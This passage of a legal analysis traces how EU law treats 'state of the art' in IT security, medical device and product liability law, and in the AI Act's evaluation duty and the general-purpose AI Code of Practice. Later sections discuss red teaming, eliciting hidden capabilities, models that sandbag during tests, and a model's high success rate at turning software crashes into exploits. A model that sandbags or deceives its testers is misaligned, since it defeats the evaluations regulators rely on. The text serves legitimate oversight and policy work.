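The proposal has its own weaknesses. Kumari and colleagues did not specify pass marks and had not yet tested the method on real software. They accept evidence ranging from a single anecdote to an analysis of many studies, so two products with the same score may be supported by evidence of very different strength. They also give every question equal weight, although they expect suitable weights to vary between fields. Someone would still have to decide which score satisfies the law. If the evidence behind it is good, a positive rating for quality comes closer than a launch date to showing that a measure's suitability is assured.

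### Official standards

Companies that want more certainty than a trade association can offer can use section 30 of the bill, which lets operators and their industry associations submit a security standard for their sector to the BSI. The BSI decides, in agreement with the civil protection office and the responsible federal supervisor, whether the standard is suitable for meeting the statutory duty. It publishes its finding and charges no fee.

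This procedure existed under the old Act. In a draft guide, the BSI told sectors to define what the standard should protect, identify the threats, analyse the risks and derive suitable measures. The water sector obtained the first approval on 1 August 2017, for a standard based on the BSI's general security catalogue and updated every year. TeleTrusT complained that it was still unclear how the sector had chosen its measures and what criteria the BSI had used to approve them. TeleTrusT has an interest in making this complaint because it publishes a rival guideline, but the weakness is real. An approved standard is safer for a company to rely on than TeleTrusT's guideline, but it explains less about why each measure is included.

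For some digital businesses, the European Commission has written the requirements itself. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 covers cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others. It turns the general duty in NIS2 into detailed requirements on matters such as access rights, backups and event logging. The Commission based these requirements largely on existing international standards. For the businesses it covers, the regulation takes priority over the German rules. In June 2025, ENISA published non-binding guidance that explains each requirement and gives examples of evidence a company could show an auditor.

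The regulation replaces much, but not all, of the open clause with a checklist. Many requirements apply only "where appropriate", and a company that considers one inappropriate has to document why. For encryption, the regulation still relies on the state of the art, and companies must review their policy in light of it at planned intervals. The Commission evidently did not want to fix in law which encryption methods are safe.

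Companies outside these sectors would also like to use the regulation as a guide. In August 2026, TeleTrusT (2026) sent the BSI a list of its members' questions about NIS2. Members asked whether the regulation's approach to independent monitoring could serve as a guide to the state of the art for businesses the regulation doesn't cover. They also asked whether particular types of product count as suitable, such as smart cards that store cryptographic keys and devices that passively copy network traffic. Official confirmation would help both buyers and sellers of these products.

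### What a court asks after a breach

The Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* that a successful attack does not necessarily mean the security was poor. That inference is tempting because disputes often reach a court only after an attack has succeeded. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls the ruling the Court's first judgment specifically on those requirements.

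In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of the national revenue agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, reasoning that outsiders had carried out the attack and that she had not proved any failure in the agency's security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the CJEU.

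The judges held that a breach alone does not prove that security measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not a guarantee against every attack. Contrary to the Sofia court, they held that in a claim for damages the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. The controller can't escape liability merely because the attackers were outsiders. It must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

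Chambers' *Liability for data breaches and the recognition of non material damage* notes that the controller has some discretion in choosing security measures, but that national courts must scrutinise the choice. According to a law report by ICLR, a court must look beyond how the controller intended to meet its duty and examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had on security. An expert report may help, but the Court of Justice did not accept that one is always necessary or always sufficient.

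This is closer review than a German nuclear regulator faces under Wyhl, because a controller is defending its own conduct and the judges have no reason to let it decide a technical dispute. The controller also bears the burden of proof. If experts remain divided about whether its measures were adequate, it has failed to prove its case and may have to pay compensation, provided the claimant has shown damage that the breach caused.

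A TeleTrusT classification would help a controller with only part of this proof. Suppose the revenue agency had given its administrators security keys but left their old passwords active as a fallback, and the hackers had used one of those passwords. The agency could show that experts recognised security keys and that the keys were on the market. But the court would still ask how much protection the keys had given while the passwords worked, and they would have given very little. The agency would do better with its own records of which alternatives it compared and when, why it rejected the expensive ones, and what happened when someone tested its systems. Under Article 32, even an approved code of conduct or certificate is only one element a controller may use to demonstrate compliance.

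## The state of the art in EU medical device and product liability law

EU medical device law and product liability law are clearer about the level they require than the GDPR, under which a company learns how good its security had to be only when a court weighs the risk, the cost and the available measures. Medical device law holds a manufacturer to practice that its field already accepts, while product liability law holds it to the much higher standard of the most advanced knowledge that anyone could have obtained.

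### Accepted practice in medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, covers products from plasters to pacemakers. Annex I requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". Manufacturers must also take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account in the measures they use to control those risks.

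The regulation does not define the phrase, so manufacturers mostly use the standards bodies' definition in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025 (ISO, 2019). Johner Institute's *Third edition of ISO 14971* quotes the definition, which describes the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" for products, processes or services, based on "consolidated findings" from science, technology and experience.

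The word "consolidated" in the definition excludes a result that one laboratory published last month. According to a note to the definition, which Trevino quotes, the state of the art is what people in technology and medicine currently and generally accept as good practice, and it need not be the most advanced solution. This standard is close to the lowest German level, the recognised rules of technology.

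Caution makes sense in medicine because a new device has a short record, and surgeons may have more accidents with it while they learn to use it. A stronger safeguard can also make a device less effective. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in operations. Turning its power down reduces the risk, but below a certain level the unit no longer works. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

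The role of cost is less clear. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it removed, and ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not consider cost in this decision. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that certifiers now treat state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. This probably brings cost back in indirectly, because a measure that few manufacturers can afford is unlikely to become accepted practice.

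Fraser and Bello y Villarino also find the definition almost circular, since it does not settle whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. For example, *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, by the British standards body BSI, reports the Commission's view that recent editions of standards reflect the state of the art even before the EU lists them in its Official Journal. Only a listed standard gives a manufacturer the presumption of conformity, so a new edition can raise legal requirements before it offers any legal protection. BSI welcomed the clarification because manufacturers would need to follow only one edition, though BSI may also benefit because it sells standards.

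### How a manufacturer documents it

The manufacturer puts the evidence in a risk management file and keeps it up to date for as long as the device is in use. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, examines the documents for most devices that could do serious harm before those devices can go on sale.

Suppose a company is developing an infusion pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. It first writes a plan with its criteria for acceptable risk, which its management must base on the state of the art. To justify these criteria, it can cite current standards, clinical guidelines, and the safety features and accident records of comparable pumps. It then lists the known and foreseeable hazards, such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5, and estimates how often each will happen and how badly it could hurt someone.

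The regulation also requires the manufacturer to look for ways to reduce risk first in the design, such as software that refuses an impossible dose, then in alarms, and last in warnings and training. The manufacturer records any remaining risk, explains why it is acceptable and tells users about it.

If one hospital is testing a pump that measures the patient's breathing and stops automatically, the manufacturer does not have to copy it, because hardly anyone has experience with it yet. But the file should show that the manufacturer knew of the alternative and had a reason for not using it. If most new pumps have such a sensor five years later, that reason will no longer be enough. The manufacturer must also use accident reports to update its estimates, and change the safeguards if the estimates turn out to be wrong.

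The phrase "generally acknowledged" applies only to judging which risks are acceptable and which safeguards are good enough. The duty to identify hazards covers every known or foreseeable hazard, so a manufacturer can't leave a published danger out of its file just because most of the profession hasn't accepted it yet.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify these rules and reduce their burden on manufacturers.

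### The development-risk defence

Product liability law applies after a product has hurt someone. The EU adopted its first product liability directive in 1985, following long negotiations that began after the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. Under the directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

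Under the development-risk defence, a producer can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Commission's first draft made producers liable even for dangers that nobody could have known about. Negotiators added the defence, and one argument for it was that insurance against unknown risks would be expensive and discourage innovation. Member states could leave the defence out of their national law.

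In the leading case, the Commission sued the United Kingdom over the wording of the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act gave a producer a defence if a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered" the defect. The Commission argued that this would let a company escape liability by showing that it had taken the usual precautions in its industry, which would turn strict liability into liability for negligence.

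In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action but interpreted the defence narrowly. The state of knowledge includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge", from any field, whatever the practices and safety standards in the producer's industry. The test is objective. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, so a producer cannot plead that it had never heard of a study. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

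The United Kingdom won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the Act differently from the directive. The Act put the burden of proof on the producer and did not restrict which knowledge counted. It also required judges to interpret it in line with the directive, and the Commission could not cite any British judgment that had failed to do so.

### A journal in Manchuria

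Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court on the case, gave the example that lawyers remember. He compared a study by an American university researcher, published in an international English-language journal, with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal not circulated outside the region. A European manufacturer has to know about the American study, but Tesauro thought it would be unreasonable to hold the manufacturer liable for missing the Chinese one. *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), a later High Court judgment published by Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, quotes his opinion at length.

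Tesauro was much stricter about scientific disagreement. If a single accessible opinion holds that a product may be dangerous, the risk is foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagrees. Unlike a medical device manufacturer, a producer facing a damages claim may not rely on what its field generally accepts.

The Court adopted the accessibility requirement without repeating the example, and left the details to national courts. The example is also dated because, as an article on Mondaq points out, anyone can now find a Chinese journal in seconds and translate it with software. The article argues that producers' problem is now the volume of research. A search for measles and encephalitis would have found a few hundred papers in 2000 and many tens of thousands by about 2019, a good share of them unreliable. The volume of papers doesn't obviously help a producer, because the Court asked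 whether the knowledge was accessible, not whether it was easy to pick out.

Mr Justice Burton, who decided the blood case, suggested unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory as a more durable example. One company's secret findings would then not count against its competitors. Burton did not have to decide the point, and his suggestion does not settle whether the company that made the discovery could also use the defence. An objective test, read literally, would allow it to, since the public state of knowledge had not changed. A court would be unlikely to accept that from a company that knew of the danger, and the victim could probably sue it for negligence anyway.

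### Known dangers that nobody can detect

In the blood case, 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C caught from blood or blood products, which most had received during surgery or after childbirth. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and put the share in Britain at 1% to 3%. The blood authority argued that it had no way to detect the virus in a particular bag.

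The parties disagreed about what a producer must be unable to discover to use the defence. The authority argued that it was the defect in the individual bag, while the claimants argued that it was the risk in blood generally. Burton agreed with the claimants. As a result, a producer that knew of a defect, or could have known of it from accessible information, cannot use the defence, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability for defective blood products*. The blood was also still defective even though the danger was impossible to avoid.

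A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from blood whose donor had been infected too recently for any test to detect the virus. The court held that the blood was defective, since the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it accepted the development-risk defence and rejected the claim. Burton's reading fits the purpose of the defence better. A producer that knows a small share of its product is dangerous can insure itself and include the premium in the price, which it can't do for a danger nobody has thought of.

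### The German airbag judgment

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already taken a similar view in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The producer could not use the defence even though the factory had carried out seven inspections using the latest technology. The court returned to the subject on 16 June 2009, in a case where a driver claimed that a car's side airbags had inflated without a collision and caused a stroke.

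The court held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that are possible under the latest state of science and technology, and that following industry practice is no excuse, because a whole industry may lag behind. The court explained this standard quite differently from the similar one for nuclear reactors. A safer design counts as possible only once it is ready for series production, not while it is on the drawing board or in trials. A manufacturer that cannot avoid a danger must weigh the risk against the product's benefits and decide whether it may sell the product at all. A nuclear authority may not make this kind of trade-off when a necessary precaution is impossible.

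For the development-risk defence, the court asked only whether anyone could have recognised the danger. As in the blood case, this meant the general risk of the chosen design, not the fault in one particular car. The court therefore applied one phrase at two levels, judging what a manufacturer has to build by proven technology and what it has to know by the most advanced accessible science.

### The new directive

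Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. The new directive includes the word "objective" in the defence itself, and its recitals confirm that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the particular company knew.

Under the 1985 directive, a court considered whether the defect could have been discovered with the knowledge available when the product went into circulation. Under the new directive, it also considers the knowledge available while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and a manufacturer that can still update it usually keeps control after the sale. If researchers publish a flaw two years after launch, the manufacturer may no longer be able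 to argue that nobody could have discovered it. Member states may still exclude this defence, though the new directive sets conditions for doing so.

### How to read the qualifiers

The words around "state of the art" therefore change what the standard requires. "Generally acknowledged" lowers the standard, because nobody has to use a method until it is generally accepted. "Scientific" raises it, especially together with "knowledge", because people can know about a danger long before they can control it. Other words specify the field. A recital of the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art "in the field of medicine", whereas the development-risk defence draws on every field.

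The unqualified phrase does not necessarily mean more than the qualified one. The ISO definition is of "state of the art" without any qualifier, yet it refers to generally accepted practice. Article 1(2) of the Medical Device Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2017) also omits the qualifier. It covers products without a medical purpose, such as contact lenses that only change the colour of the eye, and refers "in particular" to existing harmonised standards for similar medical devices. The legislature can hardly have wanted stricter safety requirements for a cosmetic lens than for one that corrects sight.

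A change in the explanatory note can also change what the definition covers. The Commission's December 2022 draft request for European standards on AI used almost the same definition as ISO, but its note left out the reference to generally accepted practice. The note said only that the state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or technically immature. A mature method that few people use would therefore fail the ISO note but could satisfy the Commission's.

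### Autonomous meaning

German readers may be tempted to settle such questions with the definitions from Kalkar, particularly because the German versions of EU laws use familiar words. The Medical Device Regulation uses *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which mixes levels in the same way as the directive on electromagnetic compatibility. Where the English text of the 1985 directive refers to "knowledge", the German text has *Stand der Wissenschaft und Technik*, almost the same phrase as in the Atomic Energy Act.

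EU law does not allow this shortcut. The Court of Justice held in *Ekro* (1984), a case about beef exports, that a term in EU law normally has an autonomous meaning, the same in every member state, unless the provision refers to national law. Judges determine that meaning from the provision's context and purpose. All language versions have equal weight, which both sides accepted in the blood case, according to the text of the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Burton used the German and French versions of the directive and judgments from other countries as guidance, but did not treat any of them as binding.

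German doctrine can be used in the same way. It offers carefully developed categories and a long record of how they work, and a lawyer may argue that one of them fits the purpose of an EU provision. But if German and French courts disagree about the provision, only the Court of Justice can settle the disagreement. The AI Act's evaluation clause contains neither "generally acknowledged" nor "scientific", so an argument that a German category fits it has to start from the rest of the Act.

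## What the AI Act and its code of practice say about evaluations

The AI Act does not define "state of the art", so the meaning of its evaluation clause depends on the clause's other words, the surrounding articles and the recitals, which explain the legislature's aims. The Code of Practice defines the phrase and sets a standard well above the accepted practice that satisfies medical device law.

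### The wording of the clause

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with" protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the clause does not mention cost. This duty is firmer than those in the GDPR and NIS2, which only require companies to take the state of the art into account along with cost. Under Article 56, the assessment measures in a code of practice should still be proportionate to the systemic risks, but the article refers to the severity and probability of those risks, not to the provider's budget.

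"Standardised" is harder to interpret, but a protocol probably qualifies if someone has written down the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring in advance, so that another team can repeat the test. If the word covered only protocols published by a standards body, nobody could have complied with the clause when it began to apply in August 2025, because no harmonised standard for these evaluations existed. Annex XI of the Act, which lists what providers must document, also counts against that narrow reading, because it lets them describe evaluations that use publicly available protocols and tools, or other methods.

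This reading also reduces a conflict within the clause. Formal standards tend to lag behind the state of the art, but a research team can write a repeatable protocol for a new technique in days or weeks.

"Reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not the model. Recital 121 of the AI Act uses the same verb for harmonised standards, which are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". The word "normally" allows for a standard that has fallen behind. Article 51(3) also uses the verb, requiring the Commission to adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". There the phrase refers to better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so within five articles the Act uses it to describe both how advanced AI technology is and how well people test it.

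The clause expressly includes adversarial testing, so a provider cannot rely on question sets alone. It must both carry out attacks on the model and document them. The purpose of the attacks must be to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so red teaming that looks only for trivial misbehaviour would not be enough. Recital 110 gives examples of these risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves.

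Under Recital 114, providers should perform the necessary evaluations, particularly before first placing a model on the market. The recital mentions both internal and independent external testing. Recital 115 covers serious incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them, which implies that a provider can test properly and still miss a danger. Similarly, the Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not prove poor security.

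### The German and French versions

In the German version, the protocols and tools must *dem Stand der Technik entsprechen*. *Stand der Technik* is the name of the middle level, and *entsprechen* means "correspond to" or "meet", which is slightly firmer than "reflect". The French version has *reflétant l'état de la technique*. Both *Stand der Technik* and *état de la technique* are also used in patent law, so the German wording adds little to the case for the middle level, especially as terms in EU law have a meaning independent of national law.

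The two versions differ more on "standardised". The French text uses *normalisés*, which is related to *norme*, the word for a formal standard. The German text uses *standardisiert*, even though the German word for a formal standard is *Norm*. The French therefore gives some support to the narrow reading, and the German to the broader one. All language versions have equal weight, so a court would look to the purpose of the clause. The narrow reading would have left the duty without content for an unknown time.

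The German term for adversarial testing, *Angriffstests* (attack tests), is clearer than the French *essais contradictoires*, which might remind a French lawyer of a hearing where both sides speak.

### Where the Act adds "generally acknowledged"

Elsewhere, the Act uses "generally acknowledged state of the art", the more lenient phrase from medical device law. Under Article 8(1), providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff, must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 25(4), their contracts with suppliers must also follow that state of the art. Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, uses the same phrase and adds technical feasibility and cost.

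The legislature used "generally acknowledged" elsewhere in the Act, so its absence from Article 55 suggests a deliberate choice not to refer to accepted practice. This inference is uncertain for two reasons. First, the phrase is also missing where the legislature probably had no special level in mind, such as the duty in Article 53 to respect copyright holders' objections "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Second, the difference may be a drafting accident. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission's 2021 proposal closely followed medical device law in its rules on acceptable risk, whereas specific provisions for general-purpose AI were added by later amendments. Whoever drafted those amendments may simply not have copied the older phrase.

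I think the omission is good evidence that providers can be required to use an evaluation method before it is generally accepted, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead of accepted practice they have to be.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 8(1) or the evaluation clause. The legislature rewrote part of Article 25(4) but kept "generally acknowledged" there (Council of the European Union, 2026). The contrast with Article 55 therefore survived the revision, though legislators may not have considered it.

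A new recital uses the phrase without the qualifier. The omnibus bans certain AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The German text, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The second condition would be unnecessary if "state of the art" already meant "shown to be effective". But recitals often repeat points for emphasis, so I would not rely much on this inference.

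The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", and a recital says that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital presumably means Article 55(2) where it cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU.

### The definition for high-risk systems

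Under the definition in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (December 2022), the state of the art relies on consolidated findings and need not include experimental or immature research. The Commission wrote this definition for standards on high-risk systems, so it does not govern Article 55. If it did, a provider could wait to use a new elicitation technique until several teams had confirmed that it worked.

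Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that the definition is circular. A company that wants to know what the state of the art requires looks at the relevant standard, which should reflect it. The committee writing that standard has to find out how far technical capability has developed, so it looks at what companies do, but those companies are already following the previous standard.

The two researchers also doubted that the definition requires the most cautious approach that current technology allows. In medical device law, "state of the art" seemed to them closer to current good practice in the industry. The difference matters for AI because AI's risks are hard to predict and a developer can always add another safeguard. Developers need to know when they may stop adding them, and the definition provides no principled way to decide.

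The circularity objection is strongest where the only evidence comes from the standards committee and the companies it observes. For model evaluations, an outsider can provide independent evidence by running an experiment. If a model fails to break into a network in the usual test, but a researcher with better tools shows that it can, the usual test has missed a capability, regardless of what the committee wrote.

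After the EU adopted the Act, the European Commission prepared a further request to the standards organisations CEN and Cenelec. The request repeats the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" from Article 8 and again concerns high-risk systems. A provider of a general-purpose model therefore has to look to the Code for more specific guidance.

### Three steps in the Code

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, following it does not conclusively prove compliance and, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of conformity.

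The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55, and can argue for a different meaning of "state of the art".

The chapter's glossary ranks methods at three levels. "Best practice" is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art.

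Suppose every provider lets a model use a command line when testing whether it can break into computers, so that doing this is best practice. Two research groups then find that models succeed far more often if several copies work together and check each other's plans. This technique is probably the state of the art, and a provider that has developed a still better one has gone beyond it. Once all providers accept using several copies, doing so becomes best practice, and a provider that has done it from the start may no longer be testing at the state of the art.

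This definition is almost the reverse of the note in the medical device standard, which defines the state of the art as what people currently accept as good practice. The Code places what providers accept one step below the state of the art. Its definition also differs from the Commission's 2022 draft because it includes the forefront of research without excluding immature work. Read alone, the definition could require a provider to use a technique that one laboratory has just published and nobody has checked, but the Code's separate requirements on scientific rigour make that reading unlikely.

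### Which tasks require the state of the art

| Task | Step the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Framework describing how the provider manages systemic risk (Measures 1.1 and 1.3) | State of the art when created; at least that when updated |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | At least the state of the art |
| Working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | At least the state of the art |
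| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | At least the state of the art |
| Testing whether safeguards work (Appendix 3.3) | At least the state of the art |
| Safeguards themselves (Measure 5.1) | "Appropriate", so best practice may be enough |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | "Appropriate", so best practice may be enough |
| Quick checks between full assessments (Measure 1.2) | No fixed step; the detailed rules for evaluations do not apply |

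The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whichever of the three steps the method belongs to. A provider may therefore protect its model with a filter that all its competitors use, if the filter is good enough for the risk. But it has to test that filter with at least state-of-the-art techniques, including attempts to get round it by clever prompting or retraining the model. This division makes sense because a provider can only know that an ordinary safeguard is sufficient by testing it well.

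Recital (a) of the Code allows signatories to use a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the systemic risk "conclusively". Measure 3.2 does not repeat this exception. But under its own terms the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, so the exception probably also applies to evaluations where a better test could add nothing.

The word "conclusively" keeps this narrow. If a model can neither receive nor produce sound, a simple check is enough to rule out that it could imitate a politician's voice by itself. But a poor score on a virology quiz rules out very little, because the testers may not have brought out what the model knows.

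A provider can also do less if its model is no riskier than an earlier one that it has already assessed. To qualify, the provider must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other known reason to expect more risk. The benchmarks can be light, but they too must be at least state of the art, so the provider cannot use an old test on which both models get full marks.

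### Rigour

The Code requires high scientific and technical rigour, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A result has internal validity if it is as scientifically accurate as possible within the test and free of methodological flaws that could undermine it. The Code's examples include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and keeping the test questions out of the training data so that the model can't simply reproduce answers it was trained on.

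Sample size alone can change the conclusion. Suppose a model fails ten independent attempts to break into a test network. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, it will fail all ten with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.26. Ten failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. A hundred failures in a row would lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 3%. A provider that reports only "no successes" leaves out the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret the result.

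A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model may look more dangerous than it is on a practice network without defenders, or safer than it is in a test without the tools criminals use. The Code suggests that providers document how the test differs from real conditions and use varied test environments.

Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this through peer review or independent repetition, or by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques, so it need not publish a test that might teach readers how to make a weapon. The Code does not define the Act's term "standardised". The reproducibility requirement comes closest to an explanation, and is consistent with reading a protocol as standardised when another team can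 repeat it.

Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Testers cannot write a complete protocol for this in advance, so the Code goes somewhat beyond a literal reading of the evaluation clause.

### Elicitation

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce under-elicitation and deception by the model. Under-elicitation occurs when testers fail to bring out an ability the model has. Deception includes sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs worse during a test.

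The Code also sets two minimum conditions that do not depend on what other providers do. Testers must be at least as able to elicit the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. They must also test the model as people are likely to use it, including with the tools that developers plan to connect to it.

In practice, these conditions may be more useful than the phrase "state of the art", because experts can disagree about where the forefront of research is. It is easier to establish that criminals already use a certain free program to make models better at hacking, and that the provider tested its model without that program. The provider would then fall short even if no competitor had used the program either. The conditions are less clear for states and other well-funded attackers, whose methods a provider can only estimate.

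### Giving reasons

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, if they rely on it to comply with the Code. They don't have to compile these reasons into one document unless the AI Office asks for them. A signatory that used an older test because it considered the new one unreliable should be able to show that it compared the two.

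The provider's report to the AI Office on each model must also describe how it ran and scored the evaluations and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reading these samples can reveal problems that aren't visible in the score, such as the model abandoning a task because a software tool crashed.

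Evaluation methods may improve after a model is on the market. If a material improvement gives the provider reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, the provider must update the report. It does not have to repeat its work just because someone has published a new paper.

The Commission can also test a model itself. Its implementing regulation of 20 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission request access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission can ask for more access than the provider's own staff have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do. The regulation covers access, the choice of independent experts and the procedure for fines, but leaves the meaning of "state of the art"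 to the Act and the Code.

### Deciding whether to proceed

Signatories decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable, but they must set out their criteria and justify them. For four risks, the Code requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. These risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories then add a safety margin that must allow for weaknesses in the tests, such as under-elicitation.

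Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

State-of-the-art testing is therefore not enough to justify a release. Suppose the best available test cannot show whether a model has a hidden ability to help with biological weapons. The provider may have met the Code's requirements for evaluations, but the test gives it no basis for calling the risk acceptable. As Measure 4.2 is worded, the provider must delay the release until it has better evidence, or add safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable even if the model has that ability.

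## How mature current methods of frontier model evaluation are

How often a provider ends up in that position depends on how good the available tests are. These tests can also be judged by the two criteria TeleTrusT applies to security products, which are whether experts recognise a method and whether it has proved itself in practice. A test has proved itself in practice if its results predict what the model does, or what people do with it, outside the test.

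Much of the recent evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general release and has safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these safeguards and is available to approved users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

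### Question sets on dangerous knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used set of questions about practical laboratory problems. In tests of this type, each question lists four to ten statements and the model must pick out every correct one (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing would succeed on at most about one question in 16. Human experts average 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scores 58%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025.

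Experts broadly accept such tests as a measure of knowledge, but a high score may not mean that the model can help someone do laboratory work. For the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose models by their scores on this test and similar ones. Beginners with access to these models, including o3, did not complete the work significantly more often than those with only the internet. The trial was too small to show that the models were useless, but it does not support using benchmark scores to predict harm.

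Language model benchmarks are often published without evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered such evidence, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 on all subjects, so tests of dangerous knowledge may be better or worse than this average. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain, as two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately.

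Small differences between scores mean little. Anthropic recently reprogrammed the virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. The score of its model Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful.

### Agent tasks and simulated networks

In computer security, testers can set much more realistic tasks. One of Anthropic's tests uses crashes that an earlier model found in Firefox 147. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws behind them. The model has to turn one of these crashes into an exploit, code that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131.

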